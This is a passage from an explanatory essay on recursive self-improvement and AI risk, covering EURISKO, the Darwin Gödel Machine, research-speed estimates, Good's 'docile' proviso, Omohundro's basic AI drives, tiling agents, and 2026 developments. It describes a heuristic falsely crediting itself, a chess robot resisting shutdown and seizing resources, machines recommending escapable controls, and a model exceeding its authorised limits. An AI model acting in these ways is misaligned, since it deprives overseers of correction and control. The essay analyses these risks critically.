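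EURISKO's changes to its own heuristics sometimes went wrong. One heuristic raised its own score by adding its name to the record of valuable discoveries that others had made. The program had no good way to tell this from a real improvement, a difficulty Good and Ashby had already met in theory. EURISKO did not achieve runaway improvement either. Lenat decided that such programs needed far more common sense, and turned to Cyc. His experience suggests that a program gains little from being able to rewrite its own methods if it can generate few good changes.

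### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models can generate plenty of ideas about what to write, at least for programs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that rewrites part of its own code using a language model. They named it after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so their system makes a change and tests the result.

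It starts with a single coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The system then repeats a cycle.

1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The agent reads the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
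4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in published software, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had learned to attempt a problem several times and have a language model choose the best attempt. When the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the original solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent.

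For the recursive part of the claim, these scores matter less than a comparison with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. In that version, the offspring got better at programming but were never used to make further changes, and the gains tapered off quickly. The full system kept improving for longer, which is evidence that better agents made better improvers. The system avoids the problem of the chess machine that can't design, because editing an agent's code is itself a programming task.

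But the system could not change the archive, the way it chose parents, or the language model that supplied all the ideas. The experiment also doesn't show improvements arriving faster and faster. One run took about two weeks and a lot of paid computing. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have gone further.

Later systems removed some of these restrictions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places next in the line, scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. This separates an agent's own skill from the skill of what it can create, as Chalmers's notation does. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version that can also edit its procedure for proposing and making changes. Like EURISKO, this version works on its own method of improvement, but it has a much better source of ideas.

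A different test shows how quickly easy gains can run out. Programmers competing to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible have made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated from interviews that a one per cent gain took a person about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

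Cunningham and Shetty, two METR researchers, compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples (*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, 2026). The robot quickly clears the low branches, and after that its usefulness depends on whether its reach grows.

### Is r above 1?

The most detailed case for a self-accelerating process comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Eth and Davidson looked at how much AI algorithms have improved with past research effort, and argue that the returns could be high enough (an r above 1) for progress to accelerate once AI does all the research.

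Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include r in a larger model. They hold computing power fixed and add two parameters, the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The second parameter sets a ceiling on progress, which the doubling model lacks.

Both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates of r, so they are not independent evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the second paper worried that its formal presentation would make crude guesses look like measurements. The worry is fair, since a small error in r changes whether the steps are predicted to get longer or shorter. Still, a crude estimate near 1 is informative, because it shows that confidence in either outcome is unjustified.

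Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough now, while people still do much of the work. They look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI would speed up its own progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three numbers and asks whether the product is above 1:

- the returns to research, r;
- how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable;
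- how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient.

They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about four and a half points. With r at 1, research speed must double over those four and a half points for the pace to hold steady, or rise by about 15 per cent per point.

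The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI helped programmers. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point.

At that rate, each doubling of software efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling needs twice the work. If nothing else grew and the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take 16 and 22 months, so progress would fade. But staff and computing power have grown greatly. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

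The calculation could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate and is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But the 9 per cent figure is an average, and the effect has probably grown as the systems have improved.

The value of r is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, at small scale, to tenfold. A figure below threefold would lower r and raise the threshold. If the tenfold figure is right and the inputs have only tripled, r is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point. The 9 per cent would then be enough, reversing the conclusion. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

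These results don't contradict Forethought's, since both are compatible with an r a little above 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI has already automated the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of thinking. Cunningham and colleagues measure how far that is from being true today.

### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies' own figures show rapid change, but they measure different things. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the figure depends partly on one AI system's assessment of another's work.

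Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. Claude helps with the rest too, so the real gain could be larger, but Anthropic does not attribute any sustained doubling of its pace to AI.

Anthropic also has a measure closer to research judgement, which compares Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Choosing the next step well should matter more to later progress than writing code quickly, though a good next step is easier to recognise than a good research programme.

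On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028.

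OpenAI's researchers use these systems heavily. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but spending alone can't show how much faster they make discoveries.

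An outside test suggests that AI agents find research judgement harder than engineering. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models. But if engineering comes to take almost no time or effort while judgement improves slowly, judgement will limit how fast research can go.

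## What did people fear from such a machine, and does the argument support the fear?

People have feared in particular that machines more capable than themselves will make them useless or dependent, that such a machine will turn on its makers, and that events will move too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, an obedient machine could leave its owners with nothing to do, and a hostile machine could act slowly enough for people to stop it.

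### The three fears in "The Last Evolution"

Campbell's narrator calls most people of 2538 "quite useless", because machines do all the productive work. The remark isn't a warning, and the narrator adds that only "some of the poorer types of man" live entirely for pleasure. After the first attack, Roal says people are defenceless and the machines must protect them, so they depend on machines for their safety as well as their food. But dependence doesn't cause the disaster, because the green beam would have killed self-reliant people just as quickly. Campbell first made dependence itself ruinous in "The Machine" (1935).

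In the 1932 story, the invaders, rather than the machines, make events move too fast for people. F-2 finds a screen against the beam too late to save more than two people. Campbell presents the machines' own speed as a reason for hope. F-2 promises to drive the invaders out because machines "can think and change far more swiftly". Turing saw the same speed as a threat in his 1951 lecture, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists as an early warning of a rapid takeover. Whether this speed helps or harms people depends on what the machines are trying to do.

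Only the white globe, the first being of force that F-2 builds, turns on its maker.

### What the two globes imply

F-2 did not intend the white globe to be hostile, and it couldn't foresee the attack because it couldn't read the globe's mind. F-2 survived because it dodged and still controlled the power plant.

The timing suggests that F-2's unexplained order to the plant prepared the beam that destroyed the globe. If so, F-2 took precautions only because it could not tell what the globe was thinking. F-2's safety depended on something outside the globe and much more powerful.

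The same arrangement might not have stopped the golden globe, which can overpower a whole fleet. Yet the narrator mentions no new safeguard, and nobody pauses to find out what went wrong. The last two people alive are under their dome and have no say in whether F-2 tries again. Campbell doesn't present this as reckless, but this part of the story supports the fear that events will move too fast for anyone to correct mistakes.

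The white globe's claim that it can exist alone doesn't explain why it shoots. A being that needs nobody has no reason to kill anybody unless they threaten it or have something it can use. The golden globe is just as independent, yet it spares even the invaders. Since both came from the same plant, Campbell's process for making a superior being doesn't determine whether the being will be kind.

### The missing premise

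Good's three steps, like Chalmers's version of them, end with machines far more intelligent than people. To conclude that such a machine will harm its makers, one needs three more claims:

1. The machine's aims differ from what its makers want.
2. Pursuing those aims would harm the makers.
3. The makers can't stop or correct the machine in time.

Self-improvement supports the claim that people can't stop the machine, because a more capable machine is harder to stop and rapid self-improvement leaves people less time to act. It doesn't show that the machine's aims will be wrong. If each redesigned version had exactly the same aims as people, faster improvement would only help people sooner.

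Fiction often assumes that machines and humans will come into conflict. In Wright's "Automata", according to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, the machines' takeover is the inevitable next stage of evolution, and only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented it. Evolution could supply the argument's missing reason for conflict, because one species can displace another without hating it. But displacement happens when two species compete for something, and a machine's designers have some choice over what it competes for, at least at the start of the chain of redesigns.

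### Good's proviso

Already in his 1959 lecture, Good said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

In 1962 Good considered the objection that a machine can't have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He answered that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that machines might have feelings. He expected even well-motivated machines to cause overpopulation, because they would end disease, and unemployment, because robots would be cheap. He hoped the machines would also suggest remedies. He wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would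 decide to join together, which seems optimistic.

In his best-known sentence on the subject, from 1965, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage usually leave out this condition, as the filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. They also tend to omit the opening claim of Good's paper, that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

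The proviso is nearly circular. People would need the machine's advice because they weren't sure how to control it, but they could rely on that advice only if the machine already shared their aims. A machine with other aims could recommend controls that it could escape. People could check the advice, but a flaw in the controls might not show until the machine was powerful enough to exploit it. The proviso also covers only the first machine. A docile machine could still mistakenly build a successor that wasn't docile, much as F-2 did.

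Good later became far more pessimistic. Barrat describes an unpublished note that Good wrote about himself in 1998, when he received an award for his work in computing. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening claim should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. Countries racing each other have a reason to skip the checks that would show whether a machine is docile.

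### Omohundro's chess robot

Good hoped that the right aim would make a machine safe. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal could still do great harm. He explained why at a conference in March 2008, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

1. The robot chooses whatever actions it expects to serve its goal best.
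2. Better software would help it in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself.
3. A change to its goal would make its future self neglect chess, so it has a reason to protect the goal.
4. A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess, so it has a reason to resist.
5. More energy, matter and computing power would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them, whoever owns them now.

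Suppose the robot expects to play 10,000 more games if it stays on. Giving up one game to guard its off switch is worthwhile if doing so raises its chance of staying on by more than 1 in 10,000. The robot can reach this conclusion without fearing death or disliking people.

Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to become more consistent in their preferences. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in a circle without ending up anywhere better. A system that examines its own design has a reason to remove faults like this. He argues that it will eventually behave as if it had a utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is. He doubts that people could stop such a system from improving itself by locking it out of its own code, since it might build another machine to make the changes.

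If Omohundro is right, almost any aim is enough to bring a machine into conflict with people, even if the aim isn't hostile, because people own resources and can switch machines off. This would even explain the white globe. F-2 controlled a plant that could destroy the globe, so the globe had a reason to shoot no matter what else it wanted.

The argument has exceptions. Omohundro describes a machine that changes its own goals, adding a desire for revenge to deter others from attacking it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. These cases are unusual, but some ordinary goals also weaken the drives. A robot that has to win one game by six o'clock and then stop would gain little from acquiring many more computers, and its goal doesn't depend on anything that happens afterwards. Omohundro says that the drives are tendencies that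 will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". So his argument shows what designers would need to prevent in a system with open-ended goals, but not that they must fail to prevent it.

### Can a machine be sure of its successor?

A machine may have strong reason to preserve its goals but have no way to do so. Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A "tiling" machine approves of successors that are like itself and have the same goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

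They looked for something like a mathematical proof because small risks add up over many redesigns. If each redesign independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spoiling the machine's goals, the goals have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand redesigns. Ordinary testing can easily miss a risk that small. A proof adds no such risk at each step if its assumptions are true.

Their problem arises as follows.

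1. Machine A acts only when its rules of proof show that the action is safe.
2. A designs B, which uses the same rules and also acts only on proof.
3. A can't foresee what B will do, especially if B is more intelligent. It knows only that B will have proved each action safe.
4. To approve of B, A must therefore prove that whatever the rules prove is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. Write □P for "the rules prove P". For rules strong enough to cover ordinary arithmetic, the theorem says that

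if the rules prove (□P → P), then they already prove P.

If A could prove □P → P for every statement P, it could do so for "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 equals 1. So A can't show in general that its own rules are trustworthy. It could approve of a successor with weaker rules, but that successor could approve only of one with still weaker rules. Trust would then decrease with each successor, as von Neumann thought complication did when simple machines built other machines.

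Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round part of the obstacle, but left the problem open for machines that reason with probabilities, as any real one must. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that there are so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any one of them will probably never apply. Yudkowsky had compared the work to chess, arguing that people who can't say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power don't understand the game well enough to write a practical program. That is a fair defence of where to begin, but language models don't prove that an action is safe before they take it, so we can learn little from the theorem about whether their successors will keep their goals.

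The logical obstacle may also be less important than it first seemed. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an idealised machine never strictly prefers to change how it makes decisions. One of their theorems relies on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the machine believes its own decisions are good, and they say such results are a long way from offering practical advice.

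Researchers call the problem of trusting a mind one can't predict "Vingean reflection". This is also the title of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares in MIRI's *New report* (2015). The name refers to Vernor Vinge, whose superintelligent character Campbell had rejected.

Proof may become more practical for programs whose requirements engineers can state exactly. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), the computer scientist Nada Amin proposes that a self-modifying system should accept only changes that come with proofs, and argues that language models and better methods of checking programs make the idea worth revisiting. This could work well for a rule such as "never delete a file without a backup", but nobody has an equally exact statement of "serve human beings". Proving that a successor keeps its predecessor's goal also would not show that the goal was right.

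### Many services instead of one agent

These problems assume a single machine with lasting goals that redesigns itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) accepts that automated research could speed up AI development and even lead to an intelligence explosion, but thinks nobody needs to build such a machine. AI research consists of many tasks that specialised systems could do separately, so the technology would improve recursively without any system rewriting itself.

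Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could do almost any task, including developing new services, but each would have a limited job. A translation system, for example, could surpass every human translator without making any plans to change the world. He rejects Omohundro's general conclusion because not every goal leads to a search for resources, and not every intelligent system pursues goals in the relevant sense. He also believes that people could guide and monitor the research from outside its main loop without slowing it much.

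The machines of 2538 divide their work in much this way until the invasion, with some doing chemistry, some carrying goods and some governing. Then they put everything into one machine, F-1. A race between companies might tempt real developers to do the same, because one system that can complete a whole project is more convenient than a hundred that need coordinating. Developers already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. These fit Drexler's model as long as each is a product with a limited job and stays within its limits. Drexler acknowledges that the services he describes could help someone build a dangerous agent and could give malicious people new powers.

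### Does the world give people time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the claim that people couldn't stop the machine in time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise around it. They also distinguish intelligence from power, since even a very capable system can act only through the access people give it. People usually give more access to systems that have proved reliable in less important work, so they would tend to notice early, while the damage was small, if a system badly misread its instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a deceptive system would be a real problem, but see it as an engineering problem, to be handled with audits, monitoring and strict limits on access.

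Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits banks and hospitals well but AI companies less well, because an AI company can use a new system in its own research as soon as the system is ready, without waiting for customers to adopt it. A good record on small tasks is also weaker evidence about a system whose abilities keep changing, since it will face situations its earlier versions never met. Still, the plant that destroyed the white globe is the sort of outside control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it worked even though F-2 understood nothing about the globe's mind.

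### Could machines help to align their successors?

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. If AI speeds up the design of new systems, it might speed up alignment too. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* by building automated researchers with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each one tried to reduce a single known fault in another model through further training. The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's rules).

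The automated researchers found methods that significantly reduced all ten faults they worked on while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The methods also worked on a test the researchers had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. The last result is the most relevant to successors, because a method found on a smaller model still helped with a larger one.

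The experiment also avoids some of the circularity in Good's proviso, because people can measure whether the fault has become rarer and don't have to trust the automated researcher. But Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public tests for them already existed. They contrast these faults with harder problems, such as supervising work that people can't judge and finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. F-2 faced the second of these problems with the white globe, and a training method that passes every test of behaviour would not necessarily have helped.

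### The warnings of 2026

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). In the tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is modest evidence for the premise missing from Good's argument, since a very capable system did not always do what its makers wanted. It is not evidence about whether self-improvement makes such behaviour more likely, because a model can overstep its limits on an ordinary task, whether people or other machines designed it. OpenAI also found the problem before releasing the model, so in this case there was time to correct it.

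The same month, Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to slow down. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Amodei sees more of this research than most people do, but his statement is a judgement, and neither it nor the available measurements establish whether AI progress can now accelerate by itself.

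The case for slowing down holds even if AI development is speeding up only because of more staff and more chips. If a thorough safety check takes three months and new models arrive every two, the checks will fall behind. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but slowing down alone is harder because of the competition that worried Good in 1998. A company or country that slows down alone may only let the others overtake it.
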